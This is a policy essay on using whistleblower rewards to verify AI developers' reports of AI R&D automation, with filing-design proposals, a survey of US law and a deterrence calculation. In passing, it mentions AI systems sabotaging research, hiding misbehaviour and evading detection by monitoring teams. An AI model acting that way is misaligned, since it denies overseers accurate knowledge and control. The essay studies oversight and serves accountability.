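# Employee whistleblower rewards as a check on AI developers' self-reports

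## Why a regulator might pay a company's staff to check its reports

A whistleblower reward programme pays people who give a government information about a violation of the law. Most of them are current or former employees of the company that broke it. The United States runs such programmes for securities fraud and for fraud against public funds. In 2026 policy groups began to propose that the companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers") report to the government how much of their own research is done by AI. The government would have few ways to check whether such a report is true. Some of the developer's employees would know immediately, and a reward might persuade them to tell the government.

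### AI R&D automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four kinds of work: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some or all of that work. It can range from a researcher only asking a model for hypotheses to a developer using teams of artificial researchers to carry out every stage.

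Writing code is the clearest example. A researcher who wanted to test a new training method used to write the program for the experiment and hunt down its errors by hand. Now the researcher can describe the experiment to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs, and then check what comes back. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published research on how far this had gone. Claude was already writing the large majority of the code that went into the company's own codebase, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*

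Parts of AI research other than coding are changing too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes an Anthropic project in which models had to propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

Governments have two main reasons to want to know how much AI research is automated. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone has built defences against them. Automation can also weaken human oversight, since fewer people follow the work closely and there is more of it to review. Chan and colleagues add that policymakers need data to decide matters such as whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

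Forecasts differ widely. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In a simple model from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI does over 99 percent of AI R&D tasks by 2032. It is also unclear how much automation has sped up progress so far. Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own measurements.

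Some pressure for government action has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that capabilities might grow faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they did not mention reports to regulators or rewards for staff.

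But pacing would depend on measurement. In IFP's version, the government would set thresholds for risky automated research, and a developer that crossed one would face incentives to move people and computing power to other work. A developer close to a threshold would gain by reporting a figure below it. The letter is poor evidence of whether staff would report their own employer, because signing it carried little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it.

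### The information problem

A developer's computing logs, code-review records and staff assignments sit on its own systems, while a regulator sees what the developer puts in its report on its AI R&D automation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress is building up in internal deployments, which developers have reason to keep private.

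Developers have a stake in what they report. Under ARI's blueprint, what the government learns from filings could lead to tighter reporting duties, and could count against a developer when examiners judge whether it has followed its own safety framework. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which removes one motive for understating, but these indirect consequences would remain.

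Investors may prefer a developer whose models visibly speed up its own research, so a company may want to give its regulator a low figure for that speed-up and its investors a high one. A developer might occasionally be tempted to overstate the figure to its regulator too, for instance if it hoped that alarming figures would bring restrictions on its rivals. A reward programme should therefore cover false filings that overstate the figure as well as those that understate it.

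Some wrong figures will be honest mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much faster people work in practice, and that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. Two careful teams could describe the same month of research very differently. Any scheme that punishes false filings has to distinguish such disagreements from lies.

Regulators usually check reports by inspection. In a random audit, for example, a regulator picks filings by chance and compares them with the developer's records. The inspectors must understand frontier AI research, and the regulator pays them whether or not anything is wrong. ARI thinks the government can maintain that expertise, but probably not enough capacity to examine every developer and every type of risk continuously. IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards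 and Innovation, the federal body that would do much of the technical work. Checking filings would be a small part of what that money covers.

Employees gain the same knowledge by doing their jobs. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, expects whistleblowers to remain a key source of information about AI no matter how sophisticated the government's other ways of gathering it become. It calls those other methods "almost nonexistent" currently.

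### From filing to award

Suppose a developer states in its filing that AI agents working without human direction used 20 percent of its research computing power last quarter, when the true share was 60 percent. An engineer who manages the computing cluster has seen the real allocation. The engineer is an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor who knows facts that would show whether a filing is true.

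The engineer tips off the regulator, identifying the false figure and the internal record that contradicts it. The regulator then opens a for-cause examination, an inspection prompted by a specific sign of trouble. This should be a smaller job than a random audit because the inspectors know which record to ask for, though they still need the legal power to demand it. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies, treats having an agency with the power to act on reports as no less important than protecting the people who make them.

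If the record confirms the tip, the regulator must still show that the developer knew its figure was false, at least under rules like ARI's, which penalise knowing falsehood and protect a developer that corrects its own errors in good faith. If it can, it imposes a sanction, say $100 million, and the engineer receives an award, usually a share of the sanction. A 20 percent share would be $20 million. If the regulator establishes no violation, the engineer gets nothing.

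The case for paying staff is that they may lose a lot of money by speaking up. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An insider with that much at stake has good reason to keep quiet about a false filing, even if they think it is wrong. An award could offset some or all of the loss.

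The main benefit to the regulator should come before anyone submits a tip, when executives decide what to put in the filing. If they believe that any of several dozen colleagues could collect $20 million by exposing a false number, it is safer for them to file the true one. A programme that worked perfectly would pay no awards, because there would be no false filings to expose. But a programme that insiders did not trust would also pay none, so a regulator could not judge success by counting tips.

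All of this is a prediction. No regulator has tried rewards on AI filings, and the evidence that they bring out information comes from other fields, chiefly securities and government contracting. Rewards may also work less well in AI research, because the threat of exposure depends on how many people know the truth, and Chan and colleagues expect that automation could lead developers to employ fewer human researchers. The number of potential informants may therefore shrink as the figure in the filing rises.

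### Three legal forms

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty US federal statutes with some form of whistleblower protection. It describes a range of measures, from rules against retaliation (dismissal, lawsuits, blacklisting or other harm to someone for reporting) through private rights to sue to monetary incentives. Payment is less common than protection against retaliation. The best-known agency programme is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanction. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) takes up this model. The False Claims Act instead allows qui tam suits, in which a private person (the relator) sues on the government's behalf for a share of what the court recovers.

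| Legal form | What the insider can receive | Who takes the case forward | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation only | A remedy if the employer retaliates | The agency, if it decides to act | California Labor Code section 1102.5 |
| Award paid by an agency | A share of the sanction, normally with protection as well | The agency, if it decides to act | SEC whistleblower programme |
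| Qui tam suit | A share of the money recovered, normally with protection as well | The relator, or the government if it takes over the suit | False Claims Act |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would give broad protection to employees who report to most federal regulators and law-enforcement agencies, to Congress or to their own supervisors. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or blacklist them. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, sets out these terms. But protection can at most return insiders to the position they had before reporting, while those who stay silent keep that position without spending years in litigation.

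An award changes that calculation but leaves the insider dependent on the agency. If officials ignore the tip or settle for a small sanction, the insider gets little or nothing. A qui tam suit, which a private person brings on the government's behalf, lets the insider act when the agency doesn't. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports a record 1,297 new qui tam complaints in 2025, up from 980 the year before. Part of that growth comes from people who search public data with AI tools, a method that would be of little use for confidential filings. The False Claims Act also concerns money that the government has lost or is owed. A false statement about research automation may involve neither, so Congress would probably have to create a new right to sue.

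### Who has proposed what, and what is in force

Beri and Baker make the fullest case for whistleblower awards in AI. They propose a dedicated office that would pay whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction for tips about violations of AI rules in general, including domestic regulation, export controls on chips and international agreements. They know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's "AI Whistleblowers" (2025), and describe it as more theoretical than their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways for states to check each other's compliance.

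A second group of proposals includes company filings but no awards for whistleblowers. ARI's proposal comes closest to a complete scheme. It calls for quarterly filings on AI R&D automation, penalties for knowingly false statements, and legal protection for whistleblowers, whose disclosures could prompt a for-cause examination, but it would not pay them. IFP recommends that Congress legislate for transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated R&D and for whistleblower protections. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up systems for confidential reporting.

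Nobody appears to have published a proposal to pay awards specifically for exposing false automation filings. ARI's blueprint is fairly close to such a programme on paper, since it already provides for punishing false statements and receiving tips. ARI leaves open how large the penalties would be, and so how much money there would be to share.

No US statute yet requires filings of this kind or provides an award for exposing a false one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says California has gone furthest among the states in protecting AI whistleblowers, though it calls the state's law imperfect. That law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Sayidali and colleagues note that it protects safety disclosures only where the danger is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A wrong percentage in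 a filing would seldom meet that test.

An older California provision, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, may be more useful. It protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes it as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, and says its main gap is that it does not cover serious risks that break no law. That gap would matter less for automation filings, because once a statute required truthful filings, a false one would be a violation, and section 1102.5 should protect an employee in California who reported it.

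US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. Sayidali and colleagues describe no provision in these three texts that pays an award. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of frontier AI, went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, says it would require transparency and independent assessments from large developers.

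The SEC examines what companies tell investors about AI, so an insider who can show that a developer misled investors by exaggerating its automation might qualify for an SEC award today. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, advises clients to substantiate their claims about AI, even though SEC enforcement and awards have both declined. No comparable award exists for an insider who shows that a developer understated its automation to an AI regulator.

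## Writing reports that an insider can show to be false

A regulator can impose a sanction, and so pay an award, only if it can prove that a statement in the filing was false. If a developer writes that AI "substantially assists" its researchers, no record could prove that phrase false, so the regulator would have nothing to punish even if an engineer handed over every log on the computing cluster. Executives who understood this would have little to fear from their staff, however large the award.

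Whoever drafts the filing form therefore decides how much a reward programme can achieve. Each figure on the form should pass a test of provable falsity:

- the rules define exactly what the developer must count;
- the developer holds a record that settles the figure;
- some employees know what the record contains and can find out what the developer filed;
- the rules state how large a gap between record and filing honest error could explain.

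The best evidence that a developer knew its figure was false is often a second, conflicting figure. If executives told the board that a share was 61 percent in the same week that the company filed 38 percent, an investigator would not have to guess whether they knew the filed figure was false.

### ARI's filing scheme

ARI's blueprint gives a detailed plan for such filings. It would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI intends these thresholds to cover only a handful of companies. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the proposal in late October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

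ARI models its timetable on the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. If a developer's AI R&D automation changed materially between quarterly filings, the developer would have to file a notice within four business days of discovering the change. The notice would give the measures behind the gain and any response that the developer's safety framework had triggered.

An insider would find a missing notice harder to prove than a false quarterly figure. The four-day deadline runs from discovery, so the insider would need dated evidence that the company knew of the change, such as a message reporting that agents had taken over a stage of the work. The blueprint also gives no numerical threshold for a material change. A regulator could set one, such as a rise of ten percentage points in any reported share since the last filing.

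The quarterly filing covers four broad categories of activity. ARI would fix these in statute and leave the subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator, so that the scheme could outlast changes in how companies build AI. The main figures are auditable measures, such as the share of computing power ("compute") that went to autonomous work in each category. Developers could add their own estimates, such as researcher-equivalent hours (roughly, the human working time that AI replaced), but only as a supplement. A reward programme also needs to put auditable measures first, because engineers can check a compute share against logs, while an estimate of hours replaced depends on judgement.

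Each filing must also describe human review. ARI's test of meaningful oversight asks whether:

- people can and do step in before an AI's output enters the wider research process;
- the output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action;
- the supervisor has the information and resources to verify safety;
- the review rules keep material control in human hands.

Two honest people could disagree on most of these points. ARI therefore pairs the test with sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. An insider could compare that share with the review log, although the log may count a two-second click as an examination. Requiring developers to also report the median time per review would expose such clicks.

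Developers would have to keep internal records, and ARI would penalise them for failing to keep those records and for making knowingly false statements. Without the record-keeping penalty, a developer could protect a false figure by deleting the log that contradicted it.

ARI's protection for good-faith corrections encourages honest companies to fix mistakes, but a reward programme would need to limit it. Otherwise, a developer that heard a tip was coming could file a correction the day before, and the insider would lose the award. The protection could end when the regulator receives a tip about the figure, or when staff have reported the error internally and the developer has not corrected it within 30 days.

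### Which measures staff could contradict

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation and its effects, intended to inform companies and policymakers, not to catch lies. They acknowledge that companies would collect most of the data themselves and could understate automation for fear of government intervention, so they suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results or collect the data. Employees could provide another check on some of the metrics.

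The table covers eight of the 14. The descriptions come from Chan and colleagues, and the other columns are largely inferences about how an AI company works.

| Metric | Who would know the truth | What would prove it | How to mislead without a literal lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution: how compute divides among training, experiments, internal use of models and customers | Cluster engineers, capacity planners | Job-scheduler logs, hardware reservations | Label research agents' work as "evaluation" or "product testing" |
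| Capital share: compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | Finance staff | Accounts, R&D tax records | Move a large cost into or out of R&D |
| Researcher headcount, by team | Human resources staff, team leads | Payroll, organisation charts | Count product engineers as researchers |
| Researcher time allocation | Researchers, whoever runs the tracking software | Time-tracking data | Merge checking AI output with writing code |
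| Staff survey on productivity gains | The survey team | Raw responses | Choose the wording, team or type of average that gives the preferred figure |
| AI permission lists: what AI systems may do without human approval | Security and infrastructure engineers | Access settings and their change history | File the formal rule and omit routine exceptions |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | The managers who signed off | Decision memos, agent logs | Describe recommendations that managers always accept as "analysis" |
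| AI subversion incidents: attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Monitoring and safety teams | Alerts, incident reports | Classify attempts as misunderstood instructions |

Compute distribution, capital share and headcount are the strongest candidates for a filing that insiders can check. Companies already track compute to control costs, R&D spending for budgets and tax, and staff numbers for payroll. Falsifying these records would disrupt that work, so a dishonest developer would be more likely to misreport the figures and leave the records intact, where an insider could compare them with the filing. Permission lists are nearly as good if the regulator asks for the actual settings as well as the written policy. Chan and colleagues note that documented permissions may not match practice, and that human approval can be perfunctory.

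Their own shortlist for confidential reporting to governments instead consists of compute distribution, capital share, AI use in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. A regulator has good reason to want the last two, but they would support few awards. How crucial an AI was to a decision is subjective, and researchers might understate it to protect their reputations. Subversion has no settled definition, and if an AI system tries to evade detection, the company's honest count of incidents may be far too low.

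The figures that are easiest to prove can be the least informative. Capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. A developer that spends $1 billion on R&D, including $600 million on compute, has a capital share of 60 percent. The share would rise if chips became more expensive or the next training run were larger, even if AI did no more of the research. It would fall to 50 percent if the developer reclassified a $200 million training run as a product cost, because compute would then be $400 million of $800 million in R&D spending. Headcount is just as ambiguous. Chan and colleagues expect that it could stay high, or even grow, as long as some part of the research still needs people.

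They recommend combining the metrics for this reason. A combination is also harder to falsify. If agents have taken over most experiments, their compute use should rise, their permissions should widen, and researchers should spend more time checking output. Hiding all of that would mean misreporting data that three departments hold, and more employees would be able to notice.

### A productivity claim and a compute share

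Suppose a company states in a filing that "AI made our researchers 1.5 times as productive" and that "38% of research compute ran without human direction". An engineer at the company believes both figures are far too low.

The productivity claim could refer to lines of code, finished experiments or useful discoveries. The developer probably took the figure from a staff survey, and Chan and colleagues warn that respondents may overrate a new tool or underrate one they have grown used to. The engineer might produce records showing that the team ran three times as many experiments as a year earlier. The developer could reply that most of the extra experiments were of little use, and it might be right, so the regulator could not establish a violation.

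The developer could instead state that the median answer in its June survey of 400 researchers was 1.5. An employee on the survey team who knew the median was 2.5 could prove that statement false. This would expose a lie about the survey but would not establish how productive anyone was.

The compute claim is closer to something the engineer can check. Say research jobs used 10 million chip-hours in the quarter (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). According to the scheduler logs, 6.1 million of those hours went to jobs that AI agents started and managed without a person's approval, so the true share is 61 percent. If the developer simply filed 38 percent, the engineer could point the regulator to the log, and the regulator could repeat the division.

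But a careful developer could reach 38 percent without inventing anything. Suppose it also spent 6 million chip-hours on pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, under close human supervision. If it counts pre-training as research, the total becomes 16 million chip-hours, and 6.1 million is 38 percent of that. The developer could also read "without human direction" narrowly. If a manager spent one morning approving a month of agents' work, the developer could describe the whole month as human-directed.

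The form should give developers less choice in what they report. It could ask for the percentage of R&D chip-hours, excluding pre-training, that went to jobs an AI system started without a person approving that particular job. It should also require the numerator and denominator, so that an insider can see which one is wrong. A regulator would still want the productivity estimate, because 61 percent of compute could produce a breakthrough or a lot of waste. Under ARI's approach, the regulator would receive the estimate as a supplement and would not have to base a sanction on it.

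### Hard cases

Better definitions reduce honest disagreement but do not end it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see researchers' current use of AI as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see fairly mundane tools in a human-driven process. Measurements also vary, because software that classifies the jobs on a cluster, as Chan and colleagues suggest using, makes mistakes. If hand-checking a sample shows that the result could be off by four percentage points either way, a filing of 38 percent is consistent with a true share from 34 to 42 percent. An engineer who believes the true share is 41 percent therefore has no case, but one who can prove it is 61 percent does.

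A developer could exploit that margin by always filing the lowest defensible number. Requiring the developer to use the same method every quarter and to file the software's unadjusted output would limit the gain. Small lies inside the margin would go unpunished. That is tolerable unless the regulator attaches consequences to a threshold, because a developer just above the threshold might need to understate its number by only three or four points to get below it.

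Selective definitions are more dangerous because they can hide a large change behind accurate numbers. Chan and colleagues caution that companies may define task categories differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. ARI would have the regulator write uniform measurement rules, but no set of rules will anticipate every way of organising research. Because ARI's penalty applies only to knowingly false statements, a developer that found a gap in the rules could file a misleading but technically true number without penalty. Extending the penalty to misleading statements would prevent some of this, and would let an insider use as evidence an email in which someone proposed a definition because it lowered the figure.

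In a large company the facts are also split among teams. A cluster engineer knows how much compute the agents used, a finance manager knows what it cost, and a policy officer writes the filing. Under ARI's scheme the filing is confidential, with public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight. The engineer might therefore know the true share and never learn that the company reported a different one. The policy officer might have copied the wrong figure from a spreadsheet in good faith, in which case nobody knowingly lied.

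Sign-offs would help with both problems. Each team could sign the figures it supplied and receive a copy of the lines that use them before the company files them. Engineers would then see any change to their numbers, and whoever made the change would have to explain it. ARI already wants each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and the regulator could require one for the filings too. Wider circulation makes leaks of commercial secrets more likely, so each team should see only its own lines. The regulator should also accept tips from people who know the true figure but have not seen the filing, since it can compare the two itself.

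A developer may avoid this check by never measuring, because it cannot misreport a figure it does not have. Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics need tools that companies have not yet built, such as time-tracking software or a system for tagging AI-written output. A duty to file reports therefore has to include a duty to measure. An insider could then report that managers switched off the logging or cancelled the survey, which is often easier to prove than a false percentage.

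### False statements that existing law covers

Even without a duty to file automation figures, developers face laws in three states that ban false statements about related subjects. Only California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is already in force. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

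The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Because both conditions must hold, a sincere but careless statement could still be a violation. In this respect California's standard is stricter than ARI's, which punishes only knowing falsehoods. But the subject matter of California's ban is much narrower. It is limited to catastrophic harm from a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A false claim that 38 percent of research compute was autonomous would probably not fall under the ban on its own.

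It could qualify if the developer's safety framework depended on it. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's framework had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also covered automated AI research. A developer that knew it had crossed such a threshold but said it had not might be lying about its compliance. This would be hard to prove, because the speed of "AI progress" is about as vague as researchers' productivity. Statements about specific safeguards are easier for an insider to disprove. If a developer declares that a person approves every large training run as a precaution against losing control of its models, an insider could disprove that with one entry from a job log.

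SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The wording of the false-statement ban does not limit it to public documents, so it should apply to these summaries too. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, but it could still be breaking the law, because its framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use and SB 53 obliges it to follow that framework.

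ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI developers, Kodama and Chen (2026) give false statements about catastrophic risk as an example of a violation that employees can report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, says California still has to respond to the prospect of AI fully automating AI research.

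New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely. It has the same false-statement ban and good-faith exception, and it requires similar internal-use summaries. A developer that wants a different schedule for the summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

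That office will also have powers that matter more for automation filings. It may consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It decides what goes into the disclosure statement that each large developer must renew every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The law lists basic details such as owners and addresses, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The law states no good-faith exception to the penalty for false information in the statement. New York might therefore be able to require automation figures without a new statute, though a developer could argue in court that this applied a law about catastrophic risk too broadly.

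Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act repeats the ban on false statements and the requirement for internal-use summaries, and from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York leave such outside checks optional, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Illinois auditor must assess compliance with the section that contains the ban, and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job. An auditor could therefore check a developer's statements about internal use against its logs, but only where those statements concern catastrophic risk or the safety framework.

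Models that a company uses only internally can escape other parts of these laws. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify ambiguous scope as one of three gaps in 2025 US and EU rules. The New York and Illinois acts, for example, define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish the transparency report required at deployment for a model used only for research inside the company.

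Federal law could change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. Such a regulator would be a natural recipient for automation filings.

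Rep. Ro Khanna has planned a harsher measure that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). If Congress passed such a ban alongside a filing duty, some developers could report truthfully only by admitting to a crime. They would have a far stronger motive to lie than under ARI's scheme, which never penalises a truthful disclosure alone.

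## Calculating when a false report stops paying

Executives considering filing a false figure have to weigh the gain against the chance of exposure and the amount the company would then pay. A short calculation shows how large the penalty must be to make lying unprofitable, and how heavily that depends on the number of people who know the truth. The amounts are assumptions for illustration, since nobody has measured them for AI developers.

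### The deterrence condition

The calculation has five symbols:

- G is what the developer gains by filing the false figure instead of the true one, and keeps even if it later pays a sanction;
- n is the number of insiders who know enough to show that the figure is false;
- q is the probability that any one of them tips off the regulator;
- s is the probability that the regulator proves the violation after a tip;
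- F is the sanction.

Each insider stays silent with probability 1 − q. If they all decide independently, the chance that every one of them stays silent is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one tip is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The regulator then proves the case with probability s. Multiplying these by the sanction gives the amount the developer should expect to pay, and lying loses money on average when

s[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]F > G.

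Suppose a false report gains the developer $200 million, each insider has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, and the regulator proves half of the cases that insiders bring. With 30 insiders, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. That leaves a 45 percent chance of a tip and a 23 percent chance that the developer pays the penalty, F, which must exceed about $880 million to outweigh the gain. With five insiders, the chance of a tip is only about 10 percent, and F must exceed about $4.2 billion.

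Under these assumptions, a $100 million sanction would do little to deter a lie worth $200 million, because even with 30 insiders it would cost the developer only $23 million on average. Better evidence would be a less expensive deterrent than bigger fines. If clear definitions and good records raised s from 50 to 80 percent, the sanction needed with 30 insiders would fall from $880 million to $550 million.

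The necessary sanction rises in proportion to G, which is probably the hardest of the five variables to estimate. If the true figure would put the developer over a threshold that restricts its research, G could be several billion dollars.

The condition also assumes that the regulator never punishes an honest developer. Beri and Baker point out that a company has less reason to comply if it expects a fine either way. The deterrent is the extra risk of punishment that lying adds. If honest developers had a 5 percent chance of a wrongful sanction, lying would add about 18 percentage points of risk instead of 23, and F would have to be about $1.1 billion.

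Another weakness is that the company pays the sanction, but its executives decide what to file. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (Anat Admati, Nathan Atkinson and Paul Pfleiderer, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that companies can adjust managers' pay in ways that weaken or cancel the deterrent effect of penalties. Insurance and indemnification can also shield executives from personal penalties. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's research progress may care little about a sanction three years later.

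### What a regulator can infer from silence

If no tip arrives, the regulator has some reason to trust the filing. It can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the regulator starts out 70 percent confident that a filing is truthful, and that truthful filings never attract tips.

Out of 100 such filings, 70 are truthful and produce no tip. The other 30 are false. With 30 insiders behind each filing, about 16 of the false ones also produce no tip. Of the 86 filings without a tip, 70 are truthful, so when no tip arrives, the regulator's confidence that a filing is truthful rises from 70 to 81 percent. With five insiders, 27 of the 30 false filings produce no tip, and its confidence rises only to 72 percent.

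The table repeats both calculations for other values of q. G stays at $200 million and s at 50 percent.

| Insiders (n) | Chance that each reports (q) | Chance of a tip | Sanction needed (F) | Confidence in the filing if no tip comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 14% | $2.9 billion | 73% |
| 30 | 2% | 45% | $880 million | 81% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% | $420 million | 98% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | $16 billion | 71% |
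| 5 | 2% | 10% | $4.2 billion | 72% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | $980 million | 80% |

An award is meant to raise q, but how much it does so depends on what each insider stands to lose. If q is 10 percent, silence from 30 people would be strong evidence that a report is accurate, but at 0.5 percent it would be almost no evidence. A regulator that didn't know q could easily become overconfident. It should at least ask each developer how many people had access to the records behind each figure.

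Repeated silence is also easy to overrate, because the 30 people who kept quiet in March probably have the same reasons to keep quiet in June. If a developer files the same false share for four quarters and the regulator treats each quarter as a new test, the regulator's confidence rises to 96 percent. But if those 30 people never change their decisions, the three later quarters add no evidence, and the regulator's confidence should stay at 81 percent.

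A month without tips after a filing is weak evidence that the filing is accurate. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers and found that at least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years.

### Why colleagues tend to stay silent together

The most damaging assumption is that insiders decide independently. Colleagues work for the same managers, hear the same rumours and often own the same shares. Among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, at least 47 percent had faced social pressure against reporting, 43 percent had feared retaliation, and 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act. Each of these can affect a whole workforce. All 30 people eventually reported, so the sample cannot show how many of their colleagues stayed quiet for the same reasons.

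Suppose that in 80 percent of cases the mood at the company keeps everyone from coming forward, and that in the other 20 percent each insider has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The average insider still has a 2 percent chance of coming forward. But with 30 insiders, the chance of a tip falls from 45 to 19 percent, the necessary sanction rises to about $2.1 billion, and the regulator's confidence in the company's report rises only to 74 percent when no tip arrives. Adding insiders hardly helps, because even a thousand of them could not raise the chance of a tip above 20 percent. In the extreme case where all 30 insiders always make the same choice, that chance is 2 percent and the sanction would have to be $20 billion.

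Insiders may also wait for each other to report. An engineer who knows that 29 colleagues have seen the same log can reasonably hope that one of them will take the risk. Paying only the first person who reports would counteract this.

For the same average probability of reporting, a tip is more likely when insiders differ in their willingness to report. If each of 30 insiders would independently report with probability 2 percent, the chance of at least one tip is 45 percent. If 29 would never report and one would do so with probability 60 percent, the average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a tip rises to 60 percent. This helps the regulator only if the developer cannot identify that person, because it would otherwise keep them away from the figures.

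### Buying silence

A dishonest developer can also try to change this calculation in its favour, most directly by paying insiders to keep quiet. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of deal in his 1986 article *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how productive the worker could be, and can hide this proof but not forge it. The worker benefits if the proof stays hidden, and may pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent the deal, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it.

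When only one engineer holds the log that contradicts a developer's filing, the developer can offer more to keep it hidden than the regulator offers for reporting it, as long as the award is only a share of the sanction. A developer that expected the log to cost it $880 million would pay the engineer almost that much to hide it, while a 20 percent award would be $176 million.

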